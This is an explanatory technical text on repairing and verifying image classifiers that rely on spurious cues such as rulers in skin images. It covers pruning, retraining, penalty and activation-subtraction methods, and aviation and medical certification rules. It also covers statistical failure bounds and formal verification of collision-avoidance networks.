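With this tint, the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma images still fell by more than 20%. Pruning had only slightly reduced the network's sensitivity to the artefacts, while retraining greatly reduced sensitivity to all three.

That fall is unexpected, because red skin counted towards "other" in the audit, and "other" is the correct output for these images, so a tint should have helped. This may be because the tint also covers the lesion, whose colour is a valid property. A cleaner test would change only the surrounding skin, as *CAMEO* (2026) does to make skin classifiers less dependent on skin tone. The retrained network had also seen pasted artefacts in training, so familiarity with pasting may explain part of its advantage.

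### Where a repair can act

Pruning and retraining are two of several options, which differ in what they change and what the developer must have.

| Repair acts on | What the developer does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | removes affected images or adds the property to every class, then retrains | the training set |
| Loss function | penalises reliance on the property during further training | labels for affected images, sometimes outlines |
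| Internal direction | subtracts the property's direction from the activations | labels for some affected images |
| Neurons | switches off those that detect the property | reliable neuron labels |
| Last layer | refits its weights on balanced data | a smaller set of images with group labels |

A repair through the loss function adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

L = L_class + λ L_penalty

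One such method, Right for the Right Reason (RRR), uses an outline of the spurious property in each image. Its penalty grows with how much small changes inside the outline affect the output. Red skin and extra brightness have no outline, so a related method, RR-ClArC, penalises sensitivity to a direction in the network's activations instead. *SpurCon* also changes the loss, but experts label only a few examples and an image encoder predicts the rest of the labels.

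A developer can find such a direction, h, by training a simple classifier to separate the activations of images with and without the property. A method called P-ClArC then needs no retraining. It replaces the activations a with

a′ = a − λh

where λ depends on the image and brings the amount of the property down to the level typical of clean images.

Subtraction can also remove valid knowledge. Suppose that in a network with two neurons, the ruler direction is (0.8, 0.6) and a ragged border produces the activations (0, 1). A picture with a ragged border and no ruler then has a component of 0.6 along the ruler direction. Subtracting that component leaves (−0.48, 0.64), so the second neuron's response to the border drops by about a third. A "reactive" version of the method limits this damage by subtracting only when an image appears to contain a ruler.

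### Repairs compared on medical data

Pahde and colleagues combined detection, labelling, correction and retesting in the Reveal2Revise framework. Labelling takes much of the human effort, so they partly automated it. Their method computes the property's direction from a few affected images and ranks the other images by how far their activations point along it. A person then checks the top-ranked images, corrects the labels, and repeats the process. For rulers, the ranking from one VGG-16 layer had an average precision of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.68 for the best single neuron. The ranking also revealed rulers that earlier labelling had missed.

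They used four datasets and planted a spurious property in one class of each:

- a black circle, like the view through a microscope, in 20% of the melanomas in ISIC 2019 (25,331 skin images)
- a timestamp in 10% of the diseased cases in HyperKvasir (10,662 images of the digestive tract)
- extra brightness in 10% of the enlarged hearts in a subset of CheXpert (28,878 chest X-rays)
- a burst of noise in 50% of the recordings with a thickened left ventricle in PTB-XL (21,837 heart recordings)

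The table shows accuracy on the skin images. In each cell, the first percentage is for clean test images and the second for images with the circle added, whatever their class.

| Repair | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 25 | 87 / 28 | 81 / 27 |
| Penalty within an outline (RRR) | 82 / 73 | 84 / 51 | 77 / 59 |
| Penalty on a direction (RR-ClArC) | 82 / 64 | 86 / 76 | 81 / 31 |
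| Subtraction from every image (P-ClArC) | 42 / 58 | 82 / 59 | 81 / 30 |
| Subtraction from affected images only | 84 / 59 | 87 / 60 | 81 / 30 |

No repair closed the gap completely, and none was best for all three networks. With VGG-16, subtraction from every image halved accuracy on clean images, which Pahde and colleagues attribute to "collateral damage". Repairs worked better for small, easily outlined properties. On the digestive-tract images, RRR raised VGG-16's accuracy on images with the timestamp from 67% to 96%, close to the 97% it reached on images without it.

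On the vision transformer, RR-ClArC reduced the measured sensitivity to the circle's direction from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. A developer who measured only this sensitivity would have concluded that the repair had worked. Presumably the network also detected the circle in ways that this direction did not capture.

Overall accuracy may not show whether a repair worked. On the heart recordings with added noise, P-ClArC raised accuracy only from 94% to 96%, but it cut the rate at which the network wrongly reported a thickened ventricle from 43% to 2%.

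### Pruning before anyone finds the fault

All these repairs require someone to have found the spurious property. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, considered a user who receives a classifier from someone else and has only images without the property. Every explanation the user inspects looks sensible. Their method weakens whatever the user's images do not activate, by multiplying each neuron's activation aᵢ by

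cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

where E is the average over those images. With λ = 1, a neuron with an average squared activation of 4 keeps 80% of its strength, and one with an average of 0.01 keeps about 1%. A refined version applies the same rule to combinations of neurons.

They tested this on a skin classifier that had learned to associate coloured patches with harmless moles, although only 1.5% of the mole images contained a patch. The refined version was the only method to raise accuracy on patched images by more than 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning the whole network on clean images barely changed that accuracy, because nothing in those images penalised the network for reacting to a patch.

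The method cannot tell a spurious property from a rare valid one. If the user's images contain no example of an unusual sign of melanoma, pruning weakens the neurons for that sign too. Linhardt and colleagues suggest accepting a 1 to 5% loss of accuracy on clean images when choosing the pruning strength. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that pruning is more common as a defence against backdoors, hidden triggers an attacker plants in a network.

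### How a property survives the repair

Pruning 40 neurons probably did little to repair the melanoma classifier because the remaining 472 also carried information about the artefacts. A neuron that responds mainly to ragged borders and slightly to red skin, for example, would have kept its valid label and escaped pruning. If red skin added 0.005 to the score through each remaining neuron, it would still add about 2.4 in total.

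*Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) measured how much of a spurious property remains usable after a repair. Within each class, Lu and Ji found the direction that separates images with the property from images without it. They tripled each image's deviation from the class average along that direction and passed the result to the network's own last layer. If the old errors return, the repair has suppressed the shortcut, but the last layer can still use it.

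In one experiment, date stamps were added to skin images, more often to those of melanomas. Restoring the shortcut cut worst-group accuracy by 31.8 percentage points in a network whose last layer had been refitted, while a network fully retrained on balanced data stayed largely stable. On three sets of ordinary photographs, the refitted network lost 9 to 25 points and the retrained one lost at most 3. Changing the activations in random directions had almost no effect, so the losses did not come from disturbing the activations in general.

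These losses alone do not show which repair is better. On bird photographs, the refitted network fell from 81.3% to about 72% after the restoration, but the balanced network started at only 50.3%. Tripling is also a stress test that may be harsher than anything in real photographs. Lu and Ji caution, however, that a network that passes could still be vulnerable to another kind of restoration.

Refitting the last layer also works only if the earlier layers detect the valid property. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compared refitting with full retraining on edited images. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy was 95.7% after refitting and 98.2% after full retraining. For a network trained from scratch on data full of shortcuts, it was 19.0% after refitting and 71.3% after full retraining.

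### When another shortcut takes over

A repair can succeed for one spurious property and still cause new errors. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi explains it with a model in which each property adds to or subtracts from a score. Suppose a melanoma's own appearance adds 2 to the score for "malignant". A ruler adds 1.5 if present and subtracts 1.5 if absent, and surgical ink likewise adds or subtracts 3. The classifier outputs "malignant" when the total is positive.

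| Melanomas with | Before repair | Ruler repaired | Ink repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler and ink | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Ruler only | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Ink only | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Before the repair, the classifier misses only melanomas with neither ruler nor ink. Repairing its use of rulers also makes it miss melanomas with a ruler but no ink, because the ruler had been compensating for the missing ink. This happens even though the classifier relies on ink no more than before. Repairing its use of ink instead fixes every group, because the lesion then outweighs the ruler, the one remaining shortcut.

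Alavi proves that in this model, repairing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in particular groups. The same pattern appeared in a test on bird photographs with two planted shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Repairing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Repairing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

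Shortcuts can also make one another harder to detect. In a network with eight planted shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven were enough to keep it the same. A test that counted changed predictions found none of the shortcuts in three of five training runs, while one that measured the change in the score found all eight.

### Verifying a repair

To verify a repair, the developer first inserts the property into images of every class and removes it from images that have it. The inserted examples should differ from those used in retraining, for instance in the design of the scale bar. The developer should record changes in both the score and the predicted class, and compare them with the effect of a harmless edit of the same kind, such as pasting in a patch of plain skin. Alavi's test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits when the comparison edits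 were too mild, and none when the comparison edits matched the edits being tested.

Edited images used for retraining need inspection too. When 5% of Alavi's edits replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy after the background repair dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%. The equivalent mistake in skin images would be pasting a ruler over the lesion.

The next step is to measure accuracy again, separately for each class and each combination of known spurious properties, because the gap between images with and without a property can shrink even when accuracy falls on both. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), a skin classifier was 26 points more accurate on images with coloured patches than on clean ones. Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images reduced the gap to 11.5 points and raised overall accuracy from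 79% to 80.5%. But accuracy on clean images fell from 61.5% to 53%, and the gap shrank only because accuracy on patched images fell more.

Finally, the developer reruns every earlier check, including those the classifier had passed. Retraining can change what each neuron detects, so neuron 272 may no longer respond to red skin, and the developer has to restart the audit with new labels. Dreyer and colleagues tested their repaired classifiers with red skin, plasters and rulers, the three properties they set out to correct. Their list of spurious properties also included hair, ink and dark corners. If the original classifier used any of these, Alavi's model predicts that the repair could have made some images with misleading hair or ink harder to classify.

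## What certifiers ask for

A repaired classifier that passes its developer's checks still needs outside approval before anyone relies on it in an aircraft or a clinic. Aviation regulators have described in unusual detail what an applicant should show for a learned model, partly because their existing rules don't fit such models well.

### Why a trained weight has no requirement behind it

Engineers who certify aircraft software start from written requirements, such as "warn the pilot if the landing gear is up below 500 feet". Programmers write code to meet each requirement and record which requirement each line implements. Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. If some lines never run, either a test is missing or the program does something no requirement calls for.

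Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neither step works for a neural network. A single weight, such as 0.037, serves no particular requirement, because training adjusted all the weights together to reduce the average error. Measuring coverage doesn't help either, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. If a skin classifier contains neurons that detect rulers, those neurons run on every image, and the coverage figure doesn't show what they do.

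The requirements are also harder to write. Nobody can list the pixel patterns that make up a runway or a melanoma, so the training examples partly replace a written requirement. Certifiers have therefore turned their attention to the data, the training process and the tests of the finished model.

### Levels of AI and levels of danger

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024, which provides guidance for early applicants and a basis for later rules. The Concept Paper sorts systems by how much authority they have, from Level 1 to Level 3. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also describes a Level 0.

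| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision |
| 1A | adds to what a person can perceive or analyse |
| 1B | helps a person choose a decision or action |
| 2A | carries out tasks under a fixed division of work, with a person overseeing it |
| 2B | works jointly with a person, and the two can redivide tasks as they go |
| 3A | decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard |
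| 3B | decides and acts without supervision |

A separate scale describes how much harm a failure could do. For airborne systems, it runs from development assurance level (DAL) A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Under Issue 02, EASA initially accepts learned components only at level C or below, and only at level D if they learned from unlabelled data. The model must also be frozen, so that it doesn't keep learning in use.

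The two scales are independent. A classifier that only advises the pilot is at Level 1, but if bad advice could destroy the aircraft, EASA would not yet accept it. Engineers can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for one part of a system because another part would contain its failures, but EASA does not currently allow this inside a learned component.

### Stating where the system is meant to work

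The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the learned component is meant to work and for which the evidence must hold. EASA derives it from a description of the whole system's operating conditions, such as weather and geography, and adds details that matter to the model. For a camera, these might include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Each parameter has a permitted range, and one range can depend on another.

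The ODD of a skin classifier could specify the camera, the magnification, the range of skin tones and whether images may contain rulers or ink. EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD and the applicant to evaluate performance across every pair of parameters, or 45 pairs for ten parameters. A developer who lists rulers as a parameter therefore has to test the classifier on images with and without them.

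That may still not expose a classifier that relies on rulers. Half of the 1,000 skin images in the invented collection contained a ruler. The ruler classifier got 450 right in each half, so its accuracy was 90% both with and without a ruler. Its failure shows up only when the developer also separates malignant from benign images, but the true class is not normally a parameter of the operating conditions.

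A developer could instead exclude rulers from the ODD. EASA wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain, in both range and distribution, so the product would need a reliable ruler detector. Exclusion works only for properties someone has thought of. If nobody lists copyright tags, a picture with a tag counts as an ordinary input.

### The W-shaped process

Aircraft developers often draw their process as a V. The left arm breaks the requirements down into a detailed design, and the right arm tests the result, from the smallest part up to the whole aircraft. EASA adds a second V for the learning steps, which turns the drawing into a W:

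1. Write the requirements for the learned component, including its ODD and the quality of data it needs.
2. Collect, label and check the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the hyperparameters, and set acceptable values for each measure of performance.
4. Train candidates and compare them on the validation set.
5. Evaluate the chosen model on the test set.
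6. Convert the model into the version that will run on board, and verify that it still behaves the same way.
7. Confirm that the data and tests covered what they should, then test the component within the full system.

EASA calls the planned work that gives confidence in these steps *learning assurance*. Its purpose is to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and performs well enough on new and difficult inputs.

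Several of the detailed objectives address problems that affect property checks. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no examples with the training and validation sets. EASA warns that if a developer changes the data or the settings after a bad test result, the test set may no longer be valid and the developer may need a new one. Applicants also have to look for errors caused by using a single data source and by sampling, cleaning and labelling the data. This search should flag a chest X-ray collection in which every COVID-19 image came from one place.

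The applicant must document any change to the model after training, such as pruning, and assess its effect. This objective would cover Dreyer and colleagues' removal of 40 neurons from the melanoma classifier. EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform in operation than in development, although it concedes that such limits are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

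Three objectives concern stability and robustness, and they cover different things:

- For the learning algorithm, the applicant analyses how the result changes with the training data, the random starting weights or the hyperparameters.
- For the trained model, the applicant adds small disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the ODD.
- For adverse conditions, the applicant tests the model on cases such as fog and snow, on inputs from outside the ODD, and on "adversarial" cases that no requirement describes but that might upset the model.

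A property check would fit easily under the last of these, since a pasted ruler is such a case. A developer could also make the check compulsory by writing it as a requirement, for example "adding a scale bar must not change the output". EASA expects applicants to verify the trained model against its requirements, so they would then have to run the check and record the result.

### Explanations for developers and authorities

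EASA separates two kinds of explanation. Pilots and controllers need brief information at the right moment about how the system reached its output. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need a more detailed account of how the model works, and three objectives cover this second group.

Objective EXP-01 has the applicant identify everyone, apart from the end users, who needs explanations. Under EXP-02, the applicant should then "characterise the need for explainability to be provided" for each of them. EASA's suggested way of meeting EXP-02 says that this need should at least support three goals:

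- making it clearer how the model's inputs lead to its outputs
- finding any bias left in the model after training
- showing an "absence of unintended behaviours"

Under EXP-03, the applicant should "identify and document the methods" that meet those needs, either for the model as a whole or for single outputs.

These objectives come closest to requiring evidence about what a model relies on. A classifier that outputs "malignant" because of a ruler in the image has both a residual bias and an unintended behaviour, and an authority could reasonably ask the applicant to rule that out. However, the three goals appear in the suggested means of compliance, not in the objective itself, and EASA sets no test the model must pass.

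EXP-03 also doesn't call for a randomisation test of the applicant's chosen method, or for planting a shortcut to see whether the method finds it. EASA's examples of suitable methods include heatmaps and the inputs that activate a neuron most, though it calls these illustrative and expects better ones to emerge. An applicant could satisfy the wording by documenting Guided Backprop, even though its heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's weights.

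EASA accepts that nobody may be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective, in which case the applicant has to deal with the remaining risk in some other way. It also asks for a measure of confidence with each output and for recordings that let investigators reconstruct what happened. Both are useful, but a classifier that relies on rulers can be highly confident and wrong, and recordings help only after the event.

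### What is in force and what is still a draft

Nearly all of this remained guidance or a proposal in late 2026.

EASA published the first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, as a draft for public comment on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second NPA would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. According to EASA's terms of reference, the affected rules range from pilot licensing to aerodromes.

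The second NPA had apparently not appeared by early September 2026. EASA's conference paper from that month lists the first NPA among its recent work but not a second. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) wrote in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the regulator was still moving toward domain-specific requirements. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the agency's work, including rulemaking, running until 2027.

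Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper came out on 3 June 2026, and EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. EASA's download page lists this version as a proposal.

The third document is a technical standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standards bodies developing it, EUROCAE and SAE International, hope that European and US regulators will accept it, as they accept the existing standard for aircraft software. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, with about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot still to work through. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

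The standard's first edition will cover only frozen models trained on labelled data, and for aircraft only up to level C. For air traffic systems, its upper limit is one level higher than that of EASA's Issue 02, so a developer could follow the standard and still have a system that EASA's guidance excludes.

Applicants don't have to wait for any of these documents. EASA already applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product when the general rules don't cover it.

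### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual products instead of general guidance. An applicant proposes a use and agrees with the FAA on what evidence will be enough. They record the agreement in an *issue paper*. Like EASA, the FAA plans to begin with frozen models in less critical roles.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about ED-324's emphasis on the development process, because it would rather see evidence about the finished model. It has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then demonstrate:

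- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- behaviour, both intended and unintended
- expected error in use
- level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes
- completeness of the data across the valid inputs

A property check amounts to a sensitivity test with a meaningful change to the input, so it would fit here. The FAA's definition of behaviour causes more difficulty. It describes intended behaviour as the model's output for inputs inside the ODD, and unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside the ODD. If the ODD allows rulers, a false alarm caused by a ruler would be an error within intended behaviour. An applicant could report a low error rate and show good behaviour outside the ODD without examining the shortcut.

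### What aviation has approved

The best-documented American case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed far more computation. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation does little harm.

Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its ODD, and the training data and process, along with test results showing that the model met its requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper that explains how such evidence can satisfy the existing rules for several kinds of equipment. This settles what the applicant must show, but the FAA must still approve the equipment for installation.

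The case is a useful precedent, but an easy one, because Collins could presumably run the original algorithm to get the right answer for almost any input. No such algorithm exists for classifying melanomas. None of the three kinds of evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe concerns what the network relies on.

In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* listed the likely first uses as systems that warn pilots of a possible runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. The detection systems are classifiers of the kind discussed here, since they have to recognise aircraft in camera images. EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work does not mention an approval of either type of system.

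### Medicine, roads and the EU AI Act

Medical device regulators have approved far more learned classifiers than aviation authorities have, mainly on evidence of how well the classifiers perform. Carmakers use standards that focus on dangerous situations, and the AI Act covers all three fields.

| Field | What the applicant must show | Who decides | Evidence about what the model relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
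| Aviation, EU | learning assurance, explainability and human factors, under guidance and special conditions | EASA | suggested under EXP-02, with no set test |
| Medical devices, US | safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence to a device already on sale | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | no general requirement |
| Medical devices, EU | safety, performance and clinical benefit | usually a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state | no specific requirement |
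| Road vehicles | no unreasonable risk, argued with the help of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | an approval authority in the EU, the manufacturer itself in the US | not prescribed, but relevant to the search for hazards |
| High-risk systems under the AI Act | risk management, sound data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | the provider or a notified body, depending on the system | examination of the data for bias, and a description of the system's general logic |

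Draft FDA guidance for medical devices, issued in January 2025, recommends reporting performance for relevant patient subgroups. This can reveal that a classifier fails on older people or darker skin, but not that it relies on rulers, unless someone also groups the images by whether they contain one. The two skin classifiers that failed on ink and scale bars had evidently been approved without a requirement to rule out reliance on those properties.

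ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken, which ordinary safety engineering can miss. A camera and its software may work as designed and still mistake a reflection for a car. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that expose such weaknesses, and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't yet know about. A spurious property fits the definition of a triggering condition well, and a property check is one way to confirm it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components and their data. Neither document is a law, and following them does not by itself give a manufacturer permission to sell a car.

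As adopted in 2024, the AI Act applies its high-risk requirements directly to medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. For aircraft and cars, these requirements take effect through each sector's own rules, which is why EASA wrote NPA 2025-07.

One of the Act's requirements is relevant to spurious properties. According to Waller's slides, providers must examine their data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety. A collection in which rulers appear mostly beside melanomas arguably has such a bias. But the Act doesn't require providers to test whether the model uses the rulers.

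The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. The adopted text set a date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates that currently apply are on the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

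### A classifier that diagnoses without a doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and refers patients without a doctor interpreting the images. The classifier's errors directly affect safety, because patients can lose their sight if it misses the disease.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The researchers compared the system's output with the judgement of an expert reading centre, which had better images. Among the 819 people with complete results, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance.

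This is much stronger evidence than results on a random split of old images, because the patients were new and the photographs came from the kind of clinic where the system would be used. Relying on a shortcut that worked only in the training collection would probably have lowered the scores.

IDx-DR also uses a form of property decomposition. Separate detectors look for signs that eye doctors recognise, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another model combines their outputs. The trial measured only the final result, so it did not test whether each detector responds to the sign it is named after.

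## How much testing and proof can establish

The IDx-DR trial found that the system missed about 13% of patients with the disease, a rate high enough to measure with 819 people. Other uses need evidence about much rarer failures. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026).

### The rule of three

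Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, independently each time. The probability that it gets through n test cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

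p ≈ 3/n

A developer who sees no failures in 300 cases can state with 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three, that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

By the same rule, T hours of operation without a failure bounds the failure rate at about 3/T per hour. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years, and retraining the model would restart the test. Certifiers of ordinary software make up for the missing test hours with traced requirements, which trained weights lack.

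Developers can apply the rule to property checks too. If they paste a ruler onto 300 benign images and no output changes, adding that ruler would change the output for fewer than about 1% of similar images.

### Tests from the wrong conditions

The derivation assumes that every test case is drawn independently from the conditions of use. A spurious property can break this assumption without any sign in the results.

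Suppose every melanoma in a collection has a ruler beside it and no benign lesion does. A classifier that detects only rulers gets 300 out of 300 test images right, and the rule of three correctly puts its error rate on that collection below 1%. But at a clinic where 5% of the photographs show a melanoma without a ruler, the classifier misses all of those melanomas, so its error rate is at least 5%. If the 300 test images had come from that clinic, the chance of classifying them all correctly would have been at most 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. Testing on 300,000 images from the original collection would lower the bound to 0.001% but wouldn't change the error rate at the clinic.

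Similar cases also provide less evidence. If the 300 photographs show only 30 patients, and the classifier tends to be right or wrong on all of a patient's photographs together, the effective number of cases is closer to 30 and the bound is closer to 10%.

### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify AI systems in two stages, based on a measured failure rate. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, that the system must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then estimates the failure rate by sampling, and the system passes if an upper bound on that rate is no higher than δ. Because δ is fixed publicly beforehand, the developer can't choose a limit after seeing the results. An outside body can repeat the test without seeing the model's weights.

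The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA works on one image at a time:

1. Make many randomly disturbed copies of the image, all within ε.
2. For each copy, record the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong class.
3. Check whether these values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a transformation that may make them fit.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong class would cross a set threshold.

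gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images from one class, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The fourth step can produce a very small estimated failure rate from little data. Suppose the wrong-class confidence in 1,000 copies averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and on a normal curve about one copy in a billion would exceed it. By the rule of three, 1,000 copies without a failure support an upper bound of only 0.3% on the failure rate, so the much smaller estimate depends on the assumption that the curve is normal.

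If one disturbance in 10,000 hits a weak spot where the wrong confidence jumps to 0.9, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 copies will hit it. The remaining values can still look normal, and the estimate is then too low by a factor of 100,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a narrow weak spot could lead to an unsafe system being certified. They also cite a comparison with exact counts on small networks, where RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the truth. An error of one percentage point is small enough for many purposes, but it is ten million times larger than one in a billion.

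The margin for sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. gRoMA takes it from Hoeffding's inequality, which for n images and an accepted chance α of being wrong gives

margin = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

With α at 1%, reducing this margin to one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if RoMA's risk estimate is zero for every image. A tighter inequality would reduce that to about 4.6 billion, the figure given by the 99% confidence version of the rule of three. Levy and Perl call Hoeffding's bound conservative but propose using it for the one-in-a-billion threshold.

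The worked example, an automatic braking system that has to detect pedestrians, has no measured results. It sets δ at one failure in a billion hours, but gRoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a rate per image is very different from a rate per hour. The procedure also samples only images that the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians in undisturbed images, the estimate doesn't include those misses.

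When the values don't fit a normal curve, one proposed remedy is to narrow ε until they do and mark the excluded conditions as uncertified. This is honest as long as the certificate lists the exclusions, but the excluded conditions may well be the difficult ones.

A classifier that relies on rulers could do very well on this test, because mild glare and noise rarely hide a ruler. If the authority included pasted and erased rulers in ε, the procedure would become a property check with a failure rate, which seems to me a better use of it than the billion-hour target.

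### Proving a property of a collision-avoidance network

Formal verification proves a property for every input in a region instead of testing a sample of them. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes such a property as a precondition on the input and a postcondition that the output must meet whenever the precondition holds. A solver then looks for a counterexample, as it does for the neuron rules that Prophecy infers.

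*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had a table of the best advice for each situation, but it took up more than 2 GB of memory, so they trained 45 small networks to imitate it in less than 3 MB. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

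Earlier certification work on such systems used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, the rule of three would bound the failure rate only at about two per million.

Katz and colleagues checked the property that if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right". The precondition limits each of the five inputs to a range. The solver then searches those ranges for values that give some other advice the best score.

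Each network has 300 hidden neurons. A neuron is on when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on, the network reduces to linear equations, which the standard simplex method handles well. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids trying them all by temporarily allowing input and output values that break a neuron's rule, then correcting them.

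Their small example has an input x between 0 and 1, two neurons N₁ = max(0, x) and N₂ = max(0, −x), and an output N₁ + N₂. To find out whether the output can be between 0.5 and 1, Reluplex proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It sets everything to 0. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
2. The output must equal N₁ + N₂, so it raises N₁ to 0.5.
3. The input to N₁ is still 0, which doesn't match, so it raises that input to 0.5.
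4. That input is x, so x becomes 0.5. The input to N₂ becomes −0.5, and N₂ stays at 0.

The values are now all consistent, so x = 0.5 is the answer. If the question were whether the output can reach 1.2, bounds would show that it can't, because N₁ cannot exceed 1 and N₂ is always 0, since −x is never positive. Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, with a neuron on or off, only when corrections and bounds fail to settle that neuron. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often settled all the others.

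The table shows the main results.

| Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | both proved for all 42 | 11 hours |
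| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The last counterexample was a real fault. The network's output differed from the table's, as simulations had already suggested, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. The 35 counterexamples in the second row came from an error in the specification. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the specification ruled out this behaviour, which turned out to be acceptable.

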